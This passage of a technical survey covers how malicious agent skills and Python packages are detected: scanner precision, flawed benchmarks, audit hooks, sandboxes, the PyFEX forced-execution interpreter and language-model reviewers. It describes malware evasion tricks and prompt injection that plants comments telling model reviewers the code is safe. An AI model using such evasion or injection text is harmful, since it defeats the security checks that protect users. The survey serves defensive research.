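Suppose that 1% of 10,000 skills are malicious. With the rates from MalSkillBench, Cisco's static mode would flag about 36 of the 100 malicious skills and 950 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its precision would be 36 out of 986, or just under 4%. The same calculation for other scanners gives:

| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged | Precision |
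|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, with model | 93 | 3,626 | 2.5% |
| Cisco, static | 36 | 950 | 3.6% |
| Sentry, full | 98 | 2,319 | 4.1% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 87 | 1,535 | 5.3% |
| Bandit4Mal | 36 | 599 | 5.7% |
| GuardDog | 15 | 121 | 11% |
| VirusTotal | 22 | 10 | 69% |

Reviewing every alarm from Cisco's static mode at five minutes each would take 82 hours and still leave 64 malicious skills undetected. VirusTotal is far more precise, but this estimate is based on only four false positives in the benchmark.

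If about 1% of tools are malicious, even a scanner that catches all of them needs a false-positive rate of about 1% for half of its alarms to be correct. If the malicious share is 0.16%, as Liu and colleagues confirmed, the false-positive rate must be about 0.16%. Of the scanners in the table, only VirusTotal achieved either rate.

The effect appeared in a test on one MaliciousSkillBench collection, which contains 21 malicious and 455 harmless skills. Wang and colleagues trained their text classifier on the other collections and applied it to this one. It found 20 of the 21 malicious skills, but only 6.5% of the skills it flagged were malicious.

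### Duplicates, wrong labels and circular tests

Benchmarks that contain copies count the same attack more than once. Wang and colleagues had 3,430 of MalSkillBench's 3,944 malicious skills left after removing exact duplicates. The largest group of identical skills in their merged data had 54 copies, so one right or wrong decision could count 54 times.

Collections that look independent can also contain copies of the same skills. MalSkillBench shares 90 skill texts with a smaller collection, Agent Skill Malware, where they account for 72.6% of the malicious records. A developer who tunes a scanner on MalSkillBench and tests it on Agent Skill Malware is largely testing it on skills already used to tune it.

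Near-copies have a similar effect and are harder to remove. In Liu and colleagues' data, one publisher produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills from a single template, and all 85 share 26 identical lines. A text rule that searched for one of those lines would have 54% recall on this set without detecting any other attack.

Wrong labels can lower a good scanner's measured detection rate. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* traces 65 apparent misses to six skills with no identifiable malicious payload, two of them from the synthetic part of MalSkillBench. Package collections have the same problem, as with the 112 harmless packages among PyFEX's supposed malware.

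Wang and colleagues also found 34 skill texts that public collections label as both malicious and harmless. One spreadsheet skill appears four times, twice under each label. The labels may differ because of the surrounding test environment, which a scanner misses if it reads only the skill. Wang and colleagues excluded all 34 texts. They also left MalSkillBench's 4,000 harmless skills out of their main set because they required stronger evidence that a skill is harmless.

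The choice of harmless samples can make a test circular. Liu and colleagues report a precision of 99.6% for their complete process, which adds sandbox runs to the static stage. But they drew the harmless skills for this test from those the static stage hadn't flagged, so these skills had already passed part of the process being tested. The test also used equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills, unlike a registry.

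A scanner can also score better on a test set built alongside it. One of the three unseen collections in MaliciousSkillBench was SkillFortifyBench, which is related to the SkillFortify scanner. Without that collection, SkillFortify's recall fell from 25.3% to 16.7%, and its false-positive rate rose from 49.9% to 59.8%.

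## Running the code to see what it does

Base64, compression and encryption can hide a payload from a scanner, but the program has to undo all of them before it can run the payload, because `exec` accepts only source text or compiled code. A defender who monitors calls to `exec` therefore sees the decoded code, whatever encoding the attacker chose and however many variables and functions the data passed through.

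### Audit hooks

Since version 3.8, Python has had a built-in way to watch this call through audit hooks, which are functions that the interpreter calls whenever a program does something from a fixed list of sensitive operations. Dower (2018) proposed the hooks in *PEP 578* (a PEP is a design document for a change to Python), partly in response to the decode-and-execute chain. A year earlier, Dower (2017) had noted in *PEP 551* that base64 often gets code past scanners that look for recognisable text in network traffic or on disk.

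The program below adds a hook that prints two kinds of event and then runs the harmless payload:

```python
import base64, sys

def log(event, args):
    if event in ("compile", "exec"):
        print(event, args)

sys.addaudithook(log)
exec(base64.b64decode("cHJpbnQoImhpIik="))
```

With the memory address shortened, the output is:

```
compile (b'print("hi")', '<string>')
exec (<code object <module> at 0x7f..., file "<string>", line 1>,)
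hi
```

The first line contains the payload in plain text. Python raises the `compile` event when the decoded bytes reach its compiler, and `<string>` appears in place of a file name. The `exec` event follows just before the code runs. It contains only a code object, so the readable text has to come from the `compile` event.

If the decoded text is itself a decoder with its own `exec`, the hook prints a pair of events for each layer, and the last `compile` event contains the payload. The earlier program with the loop produces only one pair, because it decodes the string twice before it calls `exec`.

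Hooks also report what the payload does next. Python's *Audit events table* lists more than a hundred events, including these:

| Event | What it reports |
|---|---|
| `open` | The path of a file and the mode for opening it |
| `socket.connect` | The address of a server |
| `subprocess.Popen` | A program to start, with its arguments |
| `os.system` | A shell command |
| `shutil.rmtree` | A folder to delete |
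| `marshal.loads` | The bytes of compiled code or other stored data |

Operating system logs record some of the same actions, but with less context. Dower's example is a network monitor that reports a program listening on a port but not what the program was doing at the time.

The events don't show whether code is harmful, since even importing an ordinary source file triggers them. But a defender can pass the decoded text to a static checker, which then has a readable program to parse. This doesn't work if a program gives the compiler a finished syntax tree instead of text, or if the code arrives as bytecode, which doesn't need compiling and so causes no `compile` event.

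PEP 578 says of its hooks, "This is not sandboxing", because the proposal doesn't attempt to prevent malicious behaviour. A hook can stop an operation by raising an exception, but it runs in the same process as the code it monitors. Dower (2022), in *gh-87604*, added a warning to Python's documentation that malicious code can "trivially disable or bypass" hooks added from Python. Security hooks must at least be added from C before the interpreter starts, and modules that can change memory directly must be removed or closely monitored. Heimes (2021) adds that hooks may not run very late in the interpreter's shutdown.

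Hooks also report only Python events. If a script starts `bash`, the hook reports the command but not what `bash` then does.

### A sandbox run

A sandbox puts the monitor outside the program's reach. A typical run has five steps:

1. Start a fresh virtual machine or container with no real data on it.
2. Plant decoys, such as fake passwords and access keys, in the places where people keep real ones.
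3. Install and import the package, or give an agent a task that makes it use the skill.
4. Record system calls, file accesses, new processes and network traffic.
5. Examine the record and delete the machine.

A system call is a request from a program to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. Programs in every language depend on these requests, so the record covers shell commands and compiled libraries as well as Python. For a skill that claims to convert units, an invented record might contain:

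```
open     /home/demo/.aws/credentials
connect  203.0.113.7, port 443
send     412 bytes
```

A unit converter has no reason to read a file of Amazon access keys. Reading it would be normal for a skill that manages Amazon servers, so the address that skill connects to would matter more. Decoys help because each fake key can be unique. If a decoy's exact text turns up in data going to an unrelated server, an innocent explanation is unlikely. Encryption can hide that text from the monitor, but the record still shows the file access and the connection.

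Dower recommends isolating untrusted Python with at least a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Each virtual machine has its own operating system, whereas ordinary containers share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core may let a program escape its container.

If the sandbox blocks all network access, a downloader such as the one in raw-tool fails at its first step, and the record never shows the second payload. Allowing full access means the code might attack someone else's machine during the test. A sandbox can instead allow selected connections or answer with a fake server, but the fake server can't supply the second payload unless it already has a copy.

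### What a single run misses

An ordinary run follows one path through the program, on one machine, at one time. PyLocky, ransomware that attackers emailed to European businesses, checks how much memory the machine has. If the machine has less than 4 GB, PyLocky sleeps for 9,999 seconds, nearly three hours. Sandboxes often have little memory because their operators run many of them side by side, and few operators wait that long.

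Wang and colleagues counted such conditions in the 2,961 malicious packages they used to test PyFEX:

| What the package checks or uses | Packages |
|---|---|
| Particular software or files, such as Telegram | 664 |
| The operating system | 486 |
| Timing, such as a long sleep | 345 |
| The network | 218 |
| Debugging tools | 206 |
| Signs of a sandbox | 184 |
| Processor or memory | 93 |

Some of these checks may have nothing to do with hiding. Malware that steals Telegram data has to find Telegram first, and a Windows command is useless on Linux. Whatever the reason for the check, a sandbox records no theft if it contains nothing to steal.

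Another 564 packages, with some overlap, do harm only when a program calls a particular function, so installing and importing them doesn't trigger it. Of all the packages, 59% either check the environment they run in or hide their code where normal use may not reach it.

The result of running malware can depend on when it is run, because the servers it relies on disappear. When Wang and colleagues tested the attackers' servers they had on record, only 29 still responded. A server can also send harmless content on the day of the test and change it later.

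### How PyFEX forces a program to reveal more

PyFEX, published in June 2026, is a modified CPython interpreter that tries to visit every path in a program. It has four main mechanisms.

**Forcing both branches.** In bytecode, an `if` statement becomes a conditional jump. When PyFEX reaches one, it copies the running process. The original follows the real condition, and the copy takes the other branch. Consider a harmless payload that runs only on Windows:

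```python
import base64, platform

if platform.system() == "Windows":
    exec(base64.b64decode("cHJpbnQoImhpIik="))
```

An ordinary Linux sandbox records no call to `exec`. In PyFEX, the original process also skips the call, but the copy makes it and prints `hi`. PyFEX handles the decoded code the same way, so a condition inside the payload doesn't hide the next layer. It also forces execution into and out of loops and error handlers.

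A forced branch often fails because it needs something the machine doesn't have. PyFEX intercepts the error and supplies a synthetic object, a placeholder that accepts any operation. Reading an attribute of the placeholder, calling it or adding to it produces another placeholder with a record of its origin. If the program adds 1, for example, the record becomes `ADD(Synthetic_Object, 1)`.

VBucks is a program that steals account data. It looks for a login token for the chat service Discord, uses the token to request the victim's user name and email address, and sends them to the attacker. In an empty sandbox, it finds no token and stops. PyFEX substitutes a placeholder for the token, and then for each failed reply from Discord, so the program continues. The final network call contains no real data, but PyFEX's record links it to the attempt to read the token.

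**Merging paths.** Copying the process at every condition soon produces too many copies. The malware XillenStealer distinguishes between Windows, macOS and Linux in three successive functions, which gives 27 paths (3³). PyFEX merges the copies at the first point that every path from a branch must pass through. The first process to arrive continues and takes the variables of later ones, which then end. If two paths left different values in a variable, PyFEX uses real values before placeholders and tries the alternatives if one causes an error. A process can also copy a missing value from another that is still running.

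Merging reduced the average number of processes per package from 955 to 44. The 955 average excludes 73 packages that would each have created more than 100,000 processes. One of them, ressy, was disguised as a calculator and had 10,405 `if` statements in one function, but PyFEX never ran more than three parallel processes for it.

**Calling unused functions.** PyFEX records every function the program defines. After the normal run, it calls those that haven't run yet, each in a separate process with placeholders as arguments. For a method, it first creates an object of the class. This step increased the number of executed statements by 47%, more than any other mechanism. It works well for malware because, as Wang and colleagues observed, injected payloads seldom depend on the rest of the package.

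The drawback of this coverage is that PyFEX can record behavior that would never occur in a normal run. In the earlier program with two mutually exclusive conditions on `has_icon`, PyFEX can force both branches to run and execute the decoded icon.

### What PyFEX found

PyFEX itself produces a record of function calls and their arguments. A detector built on it, PyFEXScan, gives this record to the language model GPT-4.1-mini, which judges whether the package is malicious. Wang and colleagues compared it with other tools on the 2,961 malicious packages and an equal number of popular harmless ones:

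| Tool | Main method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyFEXScan | Forced execution, with GPT-4.1-mini | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Malguard | Static analysis with machine learning | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| EA4MP | Static analysis with machine learning | 86.0% | 91.3% |
| Package Analysis | Static analysis and a sandbox, with GPT-5 | 83.8% | 93.6% |
| GuardDog | Static rules | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| Bandit4Mal | Syntax-tree rules | 71.8% | 83.8% |
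| Package Analysis, sandbox only | One ordinary run, with GPT-5 | 45.2% | 50.0% |

Half the packages were malicious, so the ordinary sandbox run's 50% precision was no better than flagging packages at random, even though GPT-5 read its results. This suggests that PyFEXScan's advantage comes mainly from the richer record rather than the language model.

Bandit4Mal ran into 95 parsing errors on the malicious packages. Even if each error had caused a miss, they would account for only about a ninth of the roughly 835 packages it missed. Most of the misses must come from code that Bandit4Mal parsed but didn't recognise as malicious.

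PyFEXScan's reported recall may be slightly too high. Wang and colleagues first ran it on their full collection and examined its apparent mistakes by hand. They found 112 harmless packages wrongly labelled malicious, which the collection's maintainers confirmed. Of these, 53 only printed text, 16 were essentially empty, and 22 contained unrelated executables that the Python code never used. The corrections are reasonable, but checking only one tool's apparent mistakes can't find wrong labels that matched the tool's results.

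The researchers also ran PyFEXScan on new PyPI uploads for 90 days from August 1, 2025. It flagged 222 of 50,427 packages, and manual review confirmed 212 as malicious and previously unknown, a precision of 95.5%. Users had downloaded them 91,648 times by then. The scan raised ten false alarms, far fewer than the more than 400 expected from the benchmark's false-positive rate of about 0.9%. One possible reason is that the popular packages in the benchmark do more than the average new upload.

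In eight of the ten false alarms, the language model analysed the record correctly but gave the wrong verdict. The other two came from penetration-testing libraries, where PyFEX had executed dangerous sample code that nobody would normally run. The recall of the live test is unknown. PyPI removed some packages that PyFEXScan had classified as harmless, including tools that check in bulk which Instagram or Amazon account names exist.

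PyGet, a package from the live test, offered to download and run a program from an address supplied by the user. It also decoded a second address from base64 and secretly downloaded and ran a program from there. A popular harmless tool makes the same sequence of calls, downloading a program and then starting it, so a list of calls can't distinguish the two packages. PyFEX's record can, because it shows whether an address came from the user or from inside the package.

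### Costs and limits of forced execution

PyFEX takes about 75 seconds per package on average. At that rate, one machine would take 44 days to process the 50,427 packages in the live test. This is manageable for a registry that checks uploads in the background, but a developer waiting for an installation would notice the delay. Large libraries take longest because they have many unused functions to call.

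PyFEX cannot fully analyze some code. If a payload's decryption key was on a server that has since disappeared, PyFEX can report that the program fetched a key, decrypted something and ran it, but not what the payload would have done. Wang and colleagues detected several packages from this pattern alone. PyFEX also exits a loop after 200 iterations by default, so it may miss the result of a longer one. For libraries written in C, it records the calls and arguments but not what happens inside.

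PyFEX also works on compiled Python, and Wang and colleagues used it on 417 malicious executables that the other tools couldn't process. But it is built for Python, and a skill can also do harm through shell commands or prose in SKILL.md. SkillDetonate, a sandbox system for agent skills from July 2026, detected 97% of attacks with a 2% false-positive rate, and it detected 87% of real-world malicious skills.

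### Containment when detection fails

A defender can also limit the harm from undetected code by following the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the rights it needs for its task. A skill that fills in PDF forms needs access to one folder of documents, but not to the user's whole home folder or saved passwords. *Auditing hooks and security transparency for CPython* (Dower and Heimes, 2019) lists running Python as an unprivileged user, restricting write access and using a firewall among the basics to have in place before adding hooks.

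The same PDF skill probably needs no network access either. Without it, raw-tool's downloader could not have fetched its second stage, and a stolen password could not be sent out. Skills that need the network can be restricted to a list of permitted addresses, but malicious code can still communicate through any large public services on the list. Of the 2,961 malicious packages, 201 communicated through messaging services such as Discord and 126 through code repositories such as GitHub, which many legitimate skills also use.

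Containment doesn't prevent a skill from misusing its legitimate permissions. A calendar skill confined to the user's calendar can still delete every appointment in it.

Attempts to restrict Python from inside CPython, by removing `exec`, `open` and other dangerous functions, have a poor record. Python once had a module for the purpose, `rexec`, but Fedora's *The Python Programming Language* warns that it can't safely contain untrusted code. Dower explains that Python needs the restricted functions for its own work. Without the ability to compile text, for example, it can't import modules from source, and if that ability remains anywhere, a program has too many indirect ways to reach it. *Python Security* therefore advises running CPython inside a sandbox instead of building one into it.

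A restricted interpreter written from scratch for a small subset of Python is more likely to work, because it contains no hidden file or network functions for a program to find. Errors in the interpreter can still let a program escape.

### Parsing is not a sandbox: the Langflow case

Langflow, a tool for building AI agents and workflows, let users send Python code to a web address for checking. Keysight's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) describes how Langflow parsed the code into a syntax tree, compiled it and ran it with `exec` without verifying who had sent it.

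Parsing was harmless because `ast.parse` only builds a tree. The danger came from the last step. According to Recorded Future's *Langflow*, the purpose was to validate function definitions, but Python evaluates some expressions in a definition, such as default values, when it creates the function. Code in those expressions runs even if nobody calls the function.

NVD's *CVE-2025-3248 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, states that a remote attacker could run arbitrary code on Langflow versions before 1.3.0 without logging in. It classifies the flaw as both code injection and missing authentication. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) lists its severity as 9.8 out of 10. On May 5, 2025, four weeks after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

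Fidelis Security's *CVE-2025-3248* reports that Langflow 1.3.0 fixed the flaw by requiring users to log in. A login limits who can submit code, but not what the code can do once it runs. A tool that only needs to check syntax can stop after `ast.parse`. If it also has to execute the code, it needs an isolated environment, even when the syntax tree contains only function definitions.

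## Having a language model read the code

PyFEXScan uses a language model to judge what a program did when it ran. A model can also read the skill itself before anything runs.

### What a model adds to rules

A language model can take into account the text around a phrase that a rule would match wherever it occurs. *SkillSieve* (Hou and Yang, 2026) describes a scanner that applies rules first and then has the model Kimi 2.5 examine whatever they flag. The rules flagged 14 of 52 packages for the office platform Feishu. Long web addresses had matched a pattern for base64, and an email skill had quoted a typical attack phrase as something to block. The model cleared 13 packages and kept the flag on one that stores a secret key in an unencrypted file.

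SkillSieve asks the model four separate questions about a skill:

- Do the instructions match the description?
- Does the skill need the permissions it asks for?
- Does it conceal anything or bypass safety checks?
- Do its scripts and commands match SKILL.md?

The last question exposed a skill whose script folder was empty although its instructions told the agent to run external programs. A syntax-tree scanner can't detect this mismatch because there is no script to parse. But separate questions can also make legitimate skills look suspicious. About a third of the model's false alarms came from cryptocurrency skills, which have to handle private keys.

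Models are especially good at detecting harmful prose. In *SkillVetBench* (2026), a model flagged all 19 prompt injections in a set of 100 skills, while VirusTotal flagged none and the scanner ClawScan flagged 3. The model also caught all 78 malicious skills in the set, though with a sample of that size, the true miss rate could still be nearly 5%.

A model can often decode a short base64 string such as `cHJpbnQoImhpIik=` without any tool. But it predicts the decoded text, so mistakes become likely in longer strings. An ordinary decoder is exact, and a scanner can run it first and give the model the result. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) does this for packages from npm, JavaScript's counterpart to PyPI. DeepSeek V4 Flash labelled one obfuscated package as probably a legitimate Google Ads library. Given the decoded code, the same model flagged a function that is named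 as a licence check but sends system details and licence credentials to an outside address.

### Text addressed to the reviewer

The attacker writes the file that the model reads and can include text aimed at the model, such as a comment stating that the code has passed a security review. Unlike a Python parser, a model reads comments. Chen and colleagues, who built SkillsMetric, point out that programs that run skills typically pass SKILL.md to the model as a user message, which gives a stranger's text the authority of the user's commands. A program that uses a model to review code should instead present the file only as untrusted data.

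*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) applies this principle to proposed code changes. Its reviewer treats everything the submitter controls as untrusted, including comments, documentation and tests. The reviewer can't accept a comment as proof that a permission check exists and has to find the check in the code.

CASHEWS removes comments and shortens long strings before passing a file to the model. This deletes some injected instructions, but a short one can survive in a string. The method also doesn't suit SKILL.md, because the agent reads the comments there too. SkillSieve instead limits what an injected instruction can do. Its models return scores and evidence in a fixed format, and the scanner never runs the skill's code, so the instruction could falsify a verdict but not start the payload.

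### Verdicts that change between runs

A language model chooses its output partly at random, so two reviews of the same file can differ. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives a bound on how often two runs make all the same choices. If a review involves L random choices, and each has a probability of at most κ of coming out the same twice, the probability that all of them match is at most κ^L. With κ = 0.99 and 100 choices, that limit is about 37%. Two runs can still reach the same verdict after making different choices. A model's temperature setting controls the randomness, but Hou and Yang note that outputs vary even at temperature 0. Using fixed rules for some of the choices helps more because it reduces L.

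*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) measured the effect by running identical scans for security flaws in JavaScript five times. Of the 158 findings that matched known flaws, 134 (85%) appeared in all five runs, compared with only 22 (14%) of the 161 other findings. Keeping only the findings that recur would therefore remove much of the noise, but repeating the scans multiplies the cost.

Verdicts on malware can vary even more. *MARS* (2026) tested compiled Windows and Linux programs and found that the share of samples with the same verdict in all ten runs ranged from 36.7% to 93.1%, depending on the model and method.

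A correct verdict can also rest on the wrong reason. In the code-change study, two automated reviewers each blocked 10 of 12 flawed changes. The first identified and substantiated the actual flaw in all ten. The second did so in only four and gave wrong explanations for the other six, so a developer who fixed only the problems it reported there would have left the real flaws in place. The comparison favours the first reviewer, which had originally discovered these 12 flaws.

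### Long files

Models process text in pieces called tokens and can handle only a limited number at once, often between 200,000 and 1,000,000. Random-looking text, such as an encoded payload, uses up this limit faster than ordinary words do. "Hello World" takes two tokens, while the shorter name `_0x50e6` takes six.

In June 2026, attackers compromised ai-sdk-ollama, an npm package with over 100,000 weekly downloads. They stored their code as a list of 1,338,787 numbers in a 4.5 MB file. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues report that detectors often skip such files entirely. A scanner should report the files it skips, as well as those it can't parse.

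The researchers tested two ways of prompting three models on 512 files of more than 25,000 tokens each. In five of the six combinations, about 30% of the files went unread. With a single prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna missed 58 of the 166 malicious files, counting unread ones as missed. CASHEWS then decoded and trimmed the files, and if a file was still too long, it sent only the three most suspicious parts. This reduced the misses to 32. The cost for the whole set rose from $6.26 to $12.07 (about 2.4 cents per file).

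### A test on 140 skills

Truong-Le and colleagues compared existing scanners with their own system, which combines static rules, a sandbox and language models. They collected 700 skills, used 560 for development and kept 140 for the test, of which 80 were malicious and 60 harmless. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision P and recall R into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is 1 for a perfect scanner and low if either precision or recall is low. It also depends on the share of samples that are malicious. A scanner that flagged all 140 skills would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.57 and an F1 of 0.73.

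The existing scanners were YARA with public rule collections, Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor, and Cisco's Skill Scanner, both with and without a model. The last four rows of the table show results for the new system when given different evidence.

| Scanner or evidence | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 | 0.42 |
| YARA | 73 | 49 | 0.72 |
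| Cisco, without a model | 73 | 33 | 0.79 |
| Cisco, with a model | 68 | 40 | 0.72 |
| Skill text only | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Skill text and static evidence | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Skill text and run-time evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Skill text and both | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

Models that read only the skill's text did slightly worse than flagging every skill. Adding static evidence cut the false alarms from 21 to 3 but also nearly halved the number of malicious skills caught. The experiment doesn't establish why, but the system starts its investigation from the lines that static rules flag, which may draw it away from the rest of the text. Those rules come from general malware scanners and mostly describe code, so they match little in a skill whose harm is in prose. Static evidence also cut the median time for this stage from 320 to 95 seconds, which is consistent with a narrower search.

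The alerts were also a poor guide to whether a skill was malicious. YARA raised an average of 106 alerts on harmless skills and 60 on malicious ones. A model that learns to discount such alerts avoids false alarms but may also dismiss real attacks.

Run-time evidence helped most. Claude Opus 4.8 tried out each skill in the sandbox, with instructions to skip anything unsafe and record what it skipped. The evidence therefore includes observations from a second model that had read the skill, so the improvement may not come from running the code alone. Adding static evidence to run-time evidence caught five more malicious skills without more false alarms, but each configuration ran only once, so the difference could partly be chance.

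Cisco's scanner with a model caught as many malicious skills as the full system but flagged 40 harmless ones instead of 5. This doesn't prove that the full system's design is better, because Cisco's scanner used the small Qwen3 8B, while the full system used the much larger Qwen3.5 122B for planning and final verdicts and also had run-time evidence and a database of threat reports. Truong-Le and colleagues say that the comparison can't separate these effects. Cisco's scanner caught fewer malicious skills and flagged more harmless ones with the small model than without it, although adding a model had greatly increased its recall on MalSkillBench.

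One of the five false alarms was a research skill that installs a vendor's tool by downloading a script and running it. The system labeled this command a benign setup instruction in one finding and remote code execution in another, and gave the skill a final risk score of 92 out of 100. Five false alarms among 60 harmless skills is a false-alarm rate of 8.3%. If only 1% of skills were malicious, about 9% of the skills flagged by a scanner with the same detection and false-alarm rates would be malicious.

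### Knowledge from past malware

A model may judge unfamiliar code better if it can compare that code with earlier cases. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a collection of such cases, partly from the mistakes of existing scanners. They ran four scanners on 18,137 PyPI packages and gathered the code the scanners flagged, rightly or wrongly, along with known malicious code. GPT-4.1 translated the code into sequences of simple actions, such as opening a connection or decoding base64. A search algorithm then looked for sequences typical of either malicious or harmless code, and the researchers reduced its 116,007 results to 304.

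Of these 304 patterns, 86 occurred only in malicious code, 192 only in harmless code and 26 in both. In one malicious pattern, the code connects to another computer and redirects the program's input, output and error messages to it, which gives that computer a command line on the machine running the code. Such patterns stay the same when variables are renamed, and other code can come between the actions.

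PyGuard, the scanner based on this work, immediately classifies any file that matches one of the 278 unambiguous patterns. GPT-4.1 compares every other file with the most similar malicious and harmless examples. The researchers tested PyGuard on 1,050 malicious and 1,019 harmless packages after obfuscating them with a tool that renames variables, rearranges control flow and encodes strings. Accuracy in the table is the share of correct verdicts.

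| Scanner | Malicious packages missed | Harmless packages flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyGuard | 10 | 25 | 98.3% |
| GuardDog | 181 | 25 | 89.6% |
| SocketAI, a three-step model review | 131 | 198 | 84.1% |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 13 | 637 | 68.6% |

GPT-4.1 alone was 96.7% accurate on readable packages, but it flagged well over half of the harmless obfuscated ones, apparently because it took obfuscation itself as a sign of malice. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached 97.7% accuracy when given the mined patterns, so the patterns mattered more than model size on this test.

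The test may overstate PyGuard's performance, because the mining and test sets can contain copies of the same malware. The 8,543 malicious packages used for mining contained only 2,283 distinct malicious snippets. PyGuard's recall was 94.1% on newer packages, compared with 99.1% on the original test set. The 19 malicious packages it missed in the original test all kept the harmful code outside their own Python files, in a dependency, a remote repository or another type of file.

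*Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes IntelGuard, a system that retrieves explanations from security companies' reports on earlier attacks. IntelGuard reached 96.5% accuracy on a similar obfuscated set, compared with 52.8% for GPT-4o mini alone. However, IntelGuard runs on GPT-4.1 mini, so part of the difference may come from the model. GPT-4o mini alone missed 880 of the 1,041 malicious packages, while GPT-4o flagged 62% of the harmless ones.

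### How results depend on the model

Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, tested 13 models on 10 malicious and 93 harmless PyPI packages. The average F1 ranged from 0.40 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.99 for GPT-4.1, and most errors were false alarms. Averaged across all the models, F1 was 0.74 with a plain request but 0.23 with a prompt that included a few worked examples. The sample had only ten malicious packages, so one verdict changes recall by ten percentage points, and none of the harmless packages exceeded 260 lines.

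In a second task, the models had to name the suspicious techniques in 370 malicious packages. They recognised only 30% of the cases of encoding, but 78% of those of dynamic evaluation. The researchers therefore recommend using models to select packages for human review, not to explain what a package does.

Newer models seem to raise fewer false alarms. In the CASHEWS test, GPT-5.6 Luna with a single prompt flagged none of the 346 harmless files, even once it could read at least part of each one. But those were ordinary large JavaScript files, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 637 false alarms from GPT-4.1. These studies all tested models older or smaller than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may make considerably fewer errors on the same files.

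### Cheap checks first, a sandbox last

In Truong-Le and colleagues' system, the language model stage took an average of 156 seconds per skill on eight graphics processors. At that rate, checking 49,592 skills one after another would take 89 days. SkillSieve's first stage, which uses text rules, syntax-tree features and metadata, processed that many skills in 31 minutes on a $440 computer. It sent only 6,871 of them (14%) to a language model, which keeps the average cost at about $0.006 per skill.

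Hou and Yang tested the stages on 55 malicious and 335 harmless skills. The first stage flagged all 55 malicious skills and 106 harmless ones. Kimi 2.5 still flagged all 55 and reduced the false alarms to 28. Three models from other developers then voted on each remaining skill and, if they disagreed, read one another's evidence and voted again. A person reviewed any skill that two of the three still considered safe. This review caught one malicious skill that a simple majority would have cleared. The vote reduced the false alarms to 5 but cleared 3 malicious skills.

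The first stage's recall was perfect partly because the researchers set its threshold just below the lowest score of any malicious skill in the same collection they tested it on. Recall matters most at this stage because skills it clears get no further checks. If three stages each caught 95% of the malicious skills they received, the whole system would catch about 86% (0.95³).

| Stage | What it can still let through |
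|---|---|
| Rules and syntax tree | Harmful prose without typical wording, computed calls, content behind a link |
| Language model | Text that misleads the model, unread parts of long files, code that arrives later |
| Sandbox | Code that waits for a date, a particular machine or an unusual request |

SkillSieve has no sandbox, but the system described in *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) uses one as its last stage to test a specific suspicion from the static analysis. It then applies fixed rules to compare the recorded events with the suspected attack, so the final verdict doesn't depend on a model's output. The result is inconclusive rather than safe if the run never reaches the suspicious line, the agent refuses the task, or time runs out. A marketplace can then hold the skill for a human reviewer, who already knows which line to examine.
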